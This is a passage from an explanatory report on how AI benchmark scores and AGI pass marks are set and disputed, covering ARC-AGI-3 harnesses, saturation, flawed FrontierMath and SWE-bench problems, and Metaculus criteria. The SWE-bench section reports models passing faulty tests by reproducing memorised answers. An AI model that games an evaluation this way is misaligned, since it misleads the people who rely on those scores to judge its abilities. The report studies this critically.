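Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A model that never finishes a game can score higher than one that always does but uses more actions. For example, a model that finishes only the first three levels, as efficiently as the baseline, scores 6/15, or 40 percent, while one that finishes all five but always takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent.

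ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A model that finished every level just within this limit would score 4 percent, since one-fifth squared is 0.04. The models tested in March scored less than 1 percent, so they must have failed most of the levels.

The foundation changed the scoring within weeks. The baseline for a level was originally the second-best of the ten human players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a switch to the median of the players who completed the level, so that one person's lucky run would no longer set the standard. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player 30, a model that took 40 would now get 56 percent instead of 25. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level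 from 1 to 1.15, so a very good score on one level can make up for a poor score on another.

These changes made a high score easier to reach, and no model was near one at the time, so they did not deny any model a pass. But they would have caused trouble if someone had already committed to act when a model scored, say, 50 percent. The release scores in the foundation's revised technical report also differed from those first reported. Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic, rose from 0.25 to 0.50 percent and from third place to first.

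### What a model may remember

ARC Prize knew that the harness could affect the result. It had let researchers build harnesses for three public games and then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. Without a harness, Opus 4.6 scored zero on two of the games. With one from Duke University, it scored 97.1 percent on one game and zero on the other. The foundation concluded that high scores from such harnesses reflect the cleverness of the people who build them, and that a real AGI would not need such help.

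It therefore planned to test all models in the same way, without tools or a special harness. A short message would tell the model that it was playing a game and trying to win, and that whatever it wrote in its reply would carry over to the next turn. Even this neutral-sounding setup determined what the model could remember.

In July 2026, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol, then its best model, had scored only 7.8 percent. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explained in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the test software threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past actions and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part.

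Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had now beaten Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 does not follow, because Opus 5 had scored its 30.2 percent on the hidden games, which are harder. With the official software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the hidden ones, so the choice of games alone made a large difference.

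Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he replied that settings were acceptable if nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them, but that harnesses made for the benchmark were not acceptable. He admitted that using different settings for different companies' models created "a potential parity issue", but said he could accept this if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly.

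### Astra's two scores

By the time GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize was using two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long records. Outsiders can't read the reasoning that it keeps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost (rounded here to the nearest hundred dollars) at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

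| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,100 | 98.6%, $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,300 | 98.4%, $18,100 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,700 | 99.9%, $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,100 | 98.4%, $19,300 |

More reasoning generally made the test cheaper to run, because Astra solved the games in fewer moves. But memory mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. A model that remembers that blue blocks are too heavy to push doesn't have to work this out again on every turn.

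Live Science reports that Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels, and on average 51.7 percent fewer per level. These figures must come from the Provider Adapter runs, since a model that did so well on nearly every level could not have scored as low as 62.7 percent. ARC Prize saw Astra write down the rules of a game as short logical statements and invent its own shorthand for planning moves, which looks much more like learning the game than trying every possible action.

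People were still much cheaper. If the run that scored 99.9 percent covered all 55 hidden games, it cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize had paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to roughly $20 per game. In 2025 the foundation had said that intelligence includes how efficiently a system uses its abilities, and that it would measure this by cost. By that measure, Astra was far below human level, although it needed only half as many moves as people did on the same games.

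Both scores are accurate, but they are useful for different purposes. The 62.7 percent score is the right one for comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's 7.8 percent also came from ARC Prize's standard software. TNW admits that its launch coverage instead compared Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent. The 99.9 percent score is more useful for judging what a customer can get from Astra, because the adapter relies on features that any developer can switch on. Testing with the adapter is also closer to the way people took the test, since they could remember their earlier moves.

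Some researchers objected that OpenAI's rivals could not use the adapter. The rivals could offer similar features for their own models, but then the models would be taking slightly different tests, as Chollet had warned. A harness can also make an older model look much stronger. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 percent, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

Suppose a government had promised in March to begin emergency inspections of AI companies once a model scored 85 percent on ARC-AGI-3. In September, OpenAI could have argued that Astra had failed with 62.7 percent, and its critics could have argued that it had passed with 99.9 percent. The foundation's published rules would not have settled the dispute, because they banned special harnesses but allowed a model to use its own tools behind the developer's interface, and OpenAI's memory settings fall between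 the two. The government would have had to specify what a model may keep between moves, whose software it runs on and which effort setting counts.

A different pass mark would have avoided the dispute. If the government had promised to act when a model beat the average person, both of Astra's scores would probably have passed, since OpenAI had estimated that the average tester scored 48 percent on the easier public games.

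The published numbers were also inconsistent. Chollet gave the Standard score as 66 percent in a post, but the foundation's table lists 62.7. An advance draft of OpenAI's announcement sent to journalists gave 98.6 percent for ARC-AGI-3, while the final version gave 99.9. Both of OpenAI's figures appear in ARC Prize's table at different effort settings, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the more flattering one.

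The five figures that OpenAI changed after publication were for other benchmarks. They included competitors' results and an older OpenAI model's score on a hacking test, which rose from 5.5 to 11.5 percent. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to explain such changes.

### What ARC Prize said before and after

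When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, it wrote that "we will have achieved AGI" once nobody can find tasks that are easy for people but challenge AI. A year later, its technical report on ARC-AGI-3 defined AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The foundation said it would measure how far AI still was from this, and called the remaining gap "definitionally a moving target" that would require new versions of the test.

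News coverage made the third version sound more decisive. Semafor reported in April 2026 that the foundation had said the test "will warn when true artificial general intelligence arrives". It also cited Chollet's comment to Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI.

In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt said that Astra had effectively reached human level on the benchmark. In the foundation's own post the same day, he repeated its earlier warning that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Knoop agreed that there was not yet enough evidence to call Astra AGI. One reason the foundation gave was that, unlike most of life, its games are closed worlds where the same action always has the same effect.

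These statements are largely consistent. The 2025 definition covers every task that anyone can find, so no single benchmark could satisfy it. The foundation was also planning a replacement before any model had done well on the games. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of a launch-day interview, reports that work on ARC-AGI-4 had begun and that a fifth version would follow. Everybody knew in March that the games were closed worlds, so this objection would have counted before Astra played them.

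Failing a test can also be good evidence that a system is not AGI, even if passing it is not good evidence that it is. Someone who cannot follow a single sentence of French does not speak it, but someone who reads one page correctly may still be unable to hold a conversation. Similarly, the models of March scored below 1 percent, which showed that they lacked something most people have. Astra's score near 100 percent showed that it had this in these games, but it may lack other things.

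The scores arguably served as a warning. They rose from under 1 percent to 99.9 percent in a little over five months, and Kamradt called Astra a "meaningful step change". By Chollet's standard, improvement this rapid represented real progress, but nobody had said beforehand what anyone should do when it happened.

The case against ARC Prize is that no machine could ever pass its test, because nobody can show that there are no tasks left that people find easy and machines find hard. Even a score of 100 percent on a benchmark would not show this. The foundation did not say how long it would search for such a task without finding one before giving up. Its way of choosing tasks also tends to preserve a gap between people and AI, since it drops tasks that fewer than two of its human testers can solve and looks for ones that AI can't do. Choosing tasks that machines find easy and people find hard,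 such as multiplying twenty-digit numbers at sight, would by the same reasoning show that people have no general intelligence.

The foundation also has an interest in the outcome, because its work is making these tests. Its funding could bias it in the opposite direction, since ARC Prize lists five leading AI companies as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3. An independent academic panel audits how the foundation verifies scores, but those audits don't show whether it has looked hard enough for new tasks.

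ARC Prize therefore did not break a promise when Astra passed, but it was a mistake to define AGI without a usable pass mark. It could set one by limiting the search for new tests. For example, it could give several outside teams a year and a fixed budget to design tests, and announce beforehand that it will declare AGI if there is no test on which ordinary people beat the best AI system by at least ten points. Critics could still reject the declaration, but everyone would know in advance what result would lead to it.

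How long each version lasted is also some evidence of how hard it is to find new gaps. The first lasted about five years before o3, the second roughly a year, and the third less than six months. This may mean the gap is closing, although developers also began to pay far more attention to ARC-AGI after the first version became famous.

In April, ARC Prize was advertising for an engineer to lead the fourth version, according to OnPageNews' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026). It does not appear to have released that version yet. If the foundation finds another set of tasks that most people can do and Astra cannot, it will have good grounds for saying that the gap remains. If Astra or its successor does well on the new version from the first day, the foundation will have to say how many more versions it intends to try.

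## How saturated benchmarks affect judgements of progress

ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly impossible for AI models to nearly solved in less than six months. The same has happened to other benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell how fast AI is improving. Scores may stop rising because models have stopped improving, or only because few questions remain that they could get right. A model with a full score may have mastered the field, or it may only be able to answer the questions in that benchmark. Ten extra points may reflect a large improvement on one part of a scale and a tiny one on another.

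### How common saturation is

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks for language models. They distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both, the top models have similar scores, but in stagnation those scores are well below the benchmark's ceiling. For example, five models that all solve about 30 percent of a set of problems may lack the same skill, and a new kind of model could still score higher.

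To measure the bunching, they take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and estimate the random error in the gap between them:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

Here m is the effective number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the real number, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. They then compare the gap with the error to get an index between 0 and 1:

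S = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]²)

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, so m is 20. If the best model scores 92 percent and the fifth 90 percent, the error is about 9 points. The 2-point gap is much smaller than the error, so the index is about 0.95. If the scores are 62 and 25 percent, the gap is about two and a half times the error, so the index is close to zero.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. Fourteen of them reached 0.9.

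That count depends heavily on how one sets m. If we set m to 400, the number of questions, instead of its square root, the index for scores of 92 and 90 percent drops from 0.95 to 0.38. Akhtar and colleagues sort benchmarks into five categories, and when they made the same change, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking of the benchmarks changed little, so we can trust it more than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

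The formula also ignores how high the scores are. Five models scoring between 30 and 32 percent would have an index of 0.98, which is higher than the index for five models scoring between 90 and 92 percent. The researchers treat the best score so far as the ceiling, and they admit they often cannot tell saturation from stagnation. Some of the 29 benchmarks may still have plenty of room for higher scores.

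The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose with age, from 43 percent of those released in the previous two years to 55 percent of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. The other was size, since benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. This follows partly from the formula for the index, in which more questions mean a smaller error. With 40,000 questions, for example, scores of 92 and 90 percent would give an index of 0.61.

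Benchmarks made by experts held up better than others of a similar age. One of the paper's examples is ARC-AGI, whose later history shows how quickly such an example can go out of date.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and warn benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to tell whether hiding the questions helps. Even if secrecy halved the chance of saturation from 50 to 25 percent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks were saturated, which would make secrecy look useless.

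### FrontierMath, from 6 to 98 percent

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original problems written by expert mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist days. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3 percent on Tier 4, and most leading models scored zero.

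Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13 percent of the problems in October 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, less than fourteen months after o4-mini scored 6.3 percent.

Astra took a corrected version of the test. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. The version it released in June fixed errors in 42 percent of the problems. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, two of which are public. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings much the same, according to posts by Epoch collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42%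 of problems*.

The corrections could have raised o4-mini's score to 37 percent at most, far below Astra's. In 2025 o4-mini solved three of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. If its answers to all twelve corrected problems had been right all along, which is extremely unlikely, it would have solved 15 of the 41 private problems in the new version.

OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had the problems and solutions for 28 of those 48, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of the 20 it could not. With so few problems, this difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that access helped that model. It doesn't show whether access helped Astra.

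OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" Tier 4. Its score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, so the test can hardly measure further improvement. But the test could still separate Astra from its rivals. In OpenAI's results, which the software company Vellum reproduces, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 both scored 87.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2 percent. Applying Akhtar and colleagues' formula to the best and worst of these four models gives an index of only about 0.18.

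A test can therefore be too saturated for one purpose and still useful for another. A customer choosing between Astra and Opus 5 could learn something from their Tier 4 scores, but a forecaster would learn almost nothing from Tier 4 about how much Astra's successor had improved.

### When faulty questions limit the score

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. OpenAI produced it in 2024 by having engineers check problems from an older benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to do such work was a key part of a risk level in its safety framework, so measurement errors could also affect its risk assessments.

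Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request in one of twelve public software projects. The model gets the report or request, along with the code as it stood before anyone fixed it, and has to write the fix. The fix must pass all the hidden tests, which check that it works and that it hasn't broken anything else.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, which might have suggested that AI was nearing its limits in programming. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI looked for another explanation. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them.

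Some tests were too narrow. One problem asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code, so that it would take account of Python's type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a function expects. The hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the request didn't mention, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

Other tests checked for more than the problem described. One problem about a mathematical function described a single fault, but its tests also checked for fixes to two others that the description left out. Models often fixed the described fault and still failed the tests.

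About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4 percent, are flawed. If nobody could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent, less than three points above the best score at the time. This ceiling is only rough, since a model will sometimes guess what a faulty test requires, but scores could still flatten even while models became much better at programming. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent. Its *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

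Models could also pass the faulty tests by using memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the problem did not explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the software's developers had probably added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then probed models from three companies, including its own, and got each to reproduce details of some problems or of the original human fixes.

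Bad tests lower scores, while remembered answers raise them. A later rise from 81 to 90 percent might therefore have come more from better memory of the answers than from better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

Something similar probably affected earlier judgments of FrontierMath. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated how many problems models of the time could solve given many attempts. Since the later review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, those errors probably account for part of that limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a clear case, a public sample problem with a mistake in the question. Several models had correctly answered the question as written.

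### What a full score still tells us

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. On a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39 percent. The new version may be harder, so the drop does not prove that Astra had memorised the old vulnerabilities. But a customer would have been badly wrong to conclude from the perfect score that Astra could break into anything.

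Full marks on a benchmark can also hide mistakes on easy questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions a question from GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong. Some models also advised walking to a nearby car wash to get the car cleaned. The newsletter compares these mistakes to human cognitive biases and expects models to catch many of them during longer pieces of work.

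Greg Burnham, Epoch AI's head of benchmarking, argued on an Epoch AI podcast that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". He said this would hold even if a model got full marks on the day the benchmark was released, because the result would still make people's vague impression of AI progress more specific. Suppose a firm's lawyers think AI has become good at reading contracts but disagree about how good. If a model correctly answers all 200 questions on a new contracts benchmark, the lawyers know they can delegate such questions, though they can't use the benchmark to choose between next year's models.

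His colleague Tom Adamczewski added that we would be much worse off if every benchmark were saturated. Both men make benchmarks for a living, so they have an interest in this debate. But they seem right that a full score is useful information, though how useful depends on whether anybody cares about the tasks.

Burnham considered GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, close to saturated, but said its tasks are much more self-contained than most jobs. A model gets the documents it needs and clear instructions, and usually produces one document. An employee also has to find out which documents matter, notice when the client has changed their mind, and get information from a colleague who is on holiday. Burnham expected a model that does well on GDPval to change how office workers spend their day, much as AI has changed programming, but not to replace them.

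### The Y-axis problem

Graphs of benchmark scores over time usually show the percentage of tasks solved. How much improvement each percentage point represents depends on which questions the benchmark's makers happened to include. Equal gains in score therefore don't necessarily reflect equal gains in capability, though people often read the graphs as if they did.

Consider three models. Model A can solve only easy problems, model B can also solve medium ones, and model C can solve everything except very hard ones. Two research groups each write a test with 100 problems:

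| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 10 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 10% | 70% | 80% |
| Second test | 10 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 10% | 20% | 80% |

If a company releases one of these models each year, progress appears to slow sharply on the first test and speed up on the second, even though the models are the same. The results differ only because the first group wrote more medium problems and the second wrote more hard ones.

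A real jump in a benchmark score can come from learning a single technique. If 60 problems all depend on that technique, a model that learns it may start solving all 60 at once. The next ten problems might require ten unrelated skills. To interpret a jump, we have to look at which problems the model newly solved.

Both tests still rank the three models correctly. A pass mark requires little more than this, because the only question is whether a system scores above or below a line. Someone who sets the line at 75 percent can ignore the shape of the graph. But someone might see scores on the second test rise by ten points a year between the first two models and predict that the line is more than five years away. This prediction treats equal gains in score as equal gains in capability, and it fails when Model C crosses the line the next year.

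### Combined scores and task lengths

One response is to combine many benchmarks, so that when one reaches its ceiling, harder ones can take over. Epoch's Capabilities Index does this with several dozen benchmarks. It assumes that each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Epoch finds the values that best fit all the scores it has. If a is 1, a model whose capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty should score about 27 percent, a model at the same level should score 50 percent, and a model two units above it should score 88 percent.

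The index can keep rising after any one benchmark is saturated, so people are much less likely to mistake a benchmark's ceiling for a slowdown in progress. But it does not solve the Y-axis problem. On every benchmark, the formula treats a rise from 27 to 50 percent as equal to a rise from 50 to 73, but nobody has shown that these are equal gains in ability. A slightly different curve might fit the scores about as well and give different distances between models.

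The zero point is arbitrary too. Epoch first gave GPT-5 an index of 2.7, and later rescaled the index so that GPT-5 scored 150. It would make no sense to say that a model scoring 165 is 10 percent more capable than GPT-5.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the trend. Suppose developers begin to concentrate on mathematics and programming, and researchers respond by writing dozens of sharper tests of those skills. The index may then rise faster partly because it gives more weight to what the new models do best. A model that was improving just as fast at something else, such as writing clearly, would get less credit.

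METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, uses time instead. It records how long skilled people need for each of its tasks, most of which involve software, and estimates the task length at which a model would succeed in half its attempts. This length is the model's 50 percent time horizon. Hours have a true zero and mean the same to everybody, so the result is easier to interpret than an index score of 150.

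Still, nobody knows whether ability is proportional to hours. METR estimated time horizons of about 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. The gain was about 426 minutes, more than all previous work on AI combined had produced, or about 1.3 doublings, after many earlier doublings. Both descriptions of the time horizons are correct, but they give very different impressions of how much the model improved.

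The time horizon has also reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. To estimate it well, METR needs tasks that a model fails about as often as it completes. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it could say only that the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. If a government had promised to act when a model could do a month's work, it would have had no reliable way to check whether a model could.

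### Tests with more room

According to Epoch AI's newsletter, reasoning benchmarks usually consist of text-only tasks that are easy to mark, that take an expert a few hours at most, and that experts do better than AI. The author thinks this approach has stopped working and suggests giving up at least one of these features.

It is fairly easy to make a test that isn't limited to text. Epoch's staff laid out and numbered the parts of an IKEA product, gave models the instructions, and asked in which step each part first appeared. The best models got about 40 percent right, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. Tests that are hard to mark take more effort, but sometimes examiners are already available. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same rules as the students' work.

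Adamczewski's benchmark MirrorCode keeps the marking easy and makes the tasks much longer. The AI must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. It gets the documentation and a working copy, and can run the copy on any input and see the output. The original programs range from simple tools of ten or a hundred lines to programs of about 100,000. In principle, the same kind of task could use the largest software ever written, which has tens of millions of lines.

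Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that he had meant the benchmark to be very hard, but AI systems could do many of the early tasks before he released it. The hardest program they had definitely rebuilt had about 16,000 lines. He guessed, without having measured it, that an engineer without AI would need several weeks to rebuild it. The best systems had not finished the programs of around 100,000 lines, but he suspected that they might with a larger computing budget.

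Adjustable difficulty lets test designers extend a test without inventing a new kind of task, but it doesn't make the test broader. A model that can reproduce a huge program exactly when it has a working copy to check against may still be poor at deciding what program a customer needs. The number of lines is also an unreliable measure of difficulty, because a long program may consist of thousands of simple, similar parts.

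Unsolved problems can test models beyond what humans can already do. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a collection of open mathematics problems that Epoch announced in January 2026. Mathematicians have tried and failed to solve each of them, but a computer program can check a proposed solution. A model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody has found, and mathematicians would value the solution for its own sake.

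Open mathematical problems are hard to use as a pass mark for general intelligence. Nearly everybody fails to solve them, so an AI that also fails may still match people at everything else. We also don't know how hard each problem is, because hundreds of people may have worked on one for thirty years while only three people spent a month each on another. If an AI solves two problems out of twenty, we learn little from the percentage until mathematicians have looked at which two it solved.

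### Choosing a test years ahead

People have not been good at predicting when models will reach a given score. In May 2026, Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4 percent chance that any system would reach 90 percent by the end of the year. Its users thought a best score between 60 and 70 percent was most likely. Less than four months later, Astra scored 97.6 percent.

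The users were not quite as wrong as they seem. When they made these forecasts, Epoch had not yet released the corrected problems, and even a perfect mathematician would have lost many marks because of errors in the old ones. The market's rules allowed for an updated version, so the users had to guess when it would come and how much it would raise scores, as well as how much AI would improve.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, found a similar tendency. It concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This finding concerns benchmark scores, which can rise faster than practical usefulness, so it does not show that experts are equally wrong about AI's effects on jobs or science.

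Anyone choosing a test now for use in 2030 should therefore expect AI to pass it sooner than seems likely today. The test can still be a good trigger, just as a driving test can be useful even if every later candidate passes. It is a bad trigger if it produces too many false alarms or missed alarms.

Faulty questions can cause both failures at once. Suppose a government had decided in 2024 to inspect any company whose model scored at least 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which would have looked like a reasonable pass mark at the time. If the rough ceiling of 83.6 percent is right, a model that was excellent at programming but had not seen the answers would have fallen just short. A weaker model that had memorised some of the answers could have passed, and in that case the government would have inspected the wrong company.

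Checking the questions beforehand helps, but it gets harder as the test gets harder. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but 42 percent still contained errors. Epoch found them with the help of AI, more than a year after it started using the benchmark. A test far beyond current models will probably contain errors that nobody can find until models are close to passing it. The people who agree on the test should therefore set aside money for repeated checks and name someone with the authority to correct mistakes.

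A trigger also gives less warning when scores rise quickly. Tier 4 scores went from 13 percent to nearly 98 in about eleven months. An agency that needed a year to hire and train inspectors would have had to start when the best model was still failing seven problems out of eight. It could do this by beginning cheap preparations at a low score and inspections at a high one.

A long-lived agreement could also borrow an idea from Metaculus and set the method for choosing tasks without fixing the tasks themselves. For a test of programming, the parties could agree that independent engineers will choose ten recent programs of about a million lines each, and that an AI passes if it rebuilds at least eight within a fixed budget. Developers would know the rules for years, but could not train on programs that nobody had written yet. The parties would still have to guess how much a pass should worry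 them, since no AI or person had yet taken the test.

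## Bets, forecasting questions and a contract settled by written criteria

People who bet on AI have to agree beforehand on what will count as a pass, what the deadline is, and who will decide. Resolution criteria are the written rules for settling a bet or forecasting question. Forecasters on the website Metaculus have used such criteria to predict when AGI will arrive, and several well-known optimists and sceptics have used them to bet against each other. From 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft also had a contract under which Microsoft would lose valuable rights once OpenAI built AGI.

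### Two questions on Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus compete for scores, not money. One of its best-known questions is when the first "weakly general" AI system will be announced. A single system must be able to do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande
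- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game. Otherwise, someone could package four separate programs together and call them one system.

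The question about the "first general AI system" is harder. Its tasks need only be possible for some people:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic equipment
- average at least 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75 percent in every subject
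- solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt

This question can close when someone demonstrates a system that does all four things, or when its developers credibly state that it can. Failing that, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. Metaculus's administrators also judge whether a Turing test was well designed.

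On 26 July 2026 both questions were still open. The median forecast was 23 August 2028 for the weak version and October 2032 for the harder one.

### How an old test can keep a question open

Nobody can win the Loebner Silver Prize any more, because the contest last took place in 2019. The words "of the type" in the Metaculus criterion allow a substitute test, but somebody has to run one that Metaculus will accept. Its administrators noticed that judges in earlier contests had asked the chatbots Winograd schemas, so they expect well-informed judges who are trying to identify the machine. The undergraduates who judged Jones and Bergen's test would probably not qualify, because they mostly made small talk.

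The 2023 forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued that the Loebner Silver Prize is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who notices that a model has trouble tracking who is standing where in a story can spend the next half hour asking about that. The SAT is easier to prepare a model for because its questions stay the same however the model answers.

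UNICORN scored above 90 percent on WinoGrande but was too specialised to do the other tasks, and the more general GPT-4 fell just short of 90 percent. Developers have since moved on to harder benchmarks and gain little prestige from publishing a WinoGrande score. Many of its questions are also faulty, so even an excellent model might lose marks it needs.

An existing system could therefore meet all four criteria without anyone having shown it. Updating the criteria would be unfair to everyone who had made a forecast under the old ones, so forecasters usually write a new question instead, such as one about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. The old question stays open under the same title, and people who quote its date often don't mention the Atari game or the discontinued prize. It is also unclear how many of the forecasters have read the rules.

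The criteria could also produce a false alarm. In *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous*, a forum user imagines training a language model further on SAT problems, WinoGrande and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The resulting model would be a single system that could talk about its answers, so it would satisfy most of the criteria. But the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks.

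### Why the forecasts moved later

The median forecast for the weak version moved later between 2025 and July 2026, although AI improved rapidly in that time. The median for the harder question also moved later, and for that question we can work out how much of the change came just from time passing.

In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 25 percent chance of a pass by 10 October 2026, a 50 percent chance by April 2030 and a 75 percent chance by April 2038. By late July 2026 nearly all of that first quarter of the probability had run out, and no system had passed. Suppose a forecaster had learned nothing else about AI. She would remove the first 25 percent and split the remaining 75 percent in half, so her new median would be where the old forecast reached

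25 + 75/2 = 62.5 percent.

That point is somewhere between April 2030 and April 2038. The actual median in July 2026 was October 2032, which is within this range. The whole delay of two and a half years could therefore be due to time passing without any AI meeting the criteria. The effect should be even larger for the weak version, because its median was closer and more of its probability was on dates that have now passed.

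But forecasters had also seen rapid progress in AI, which should have moved their dates earlier, so something must have offset it. They may have decided that nobody was going to run the tests, or that models were still far from getting past a determined judge. The group forecasting on the harder question also grew, from about 1,500 people to about 1,900. We can't tell from the median which of these mattered most, so it is poor evidence that forecasters thought AI was slowing down. Metaculus could find out by also asking whether the best available model would pass if someone ran all four tests on it next month.

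### Kapor and Kurzweil

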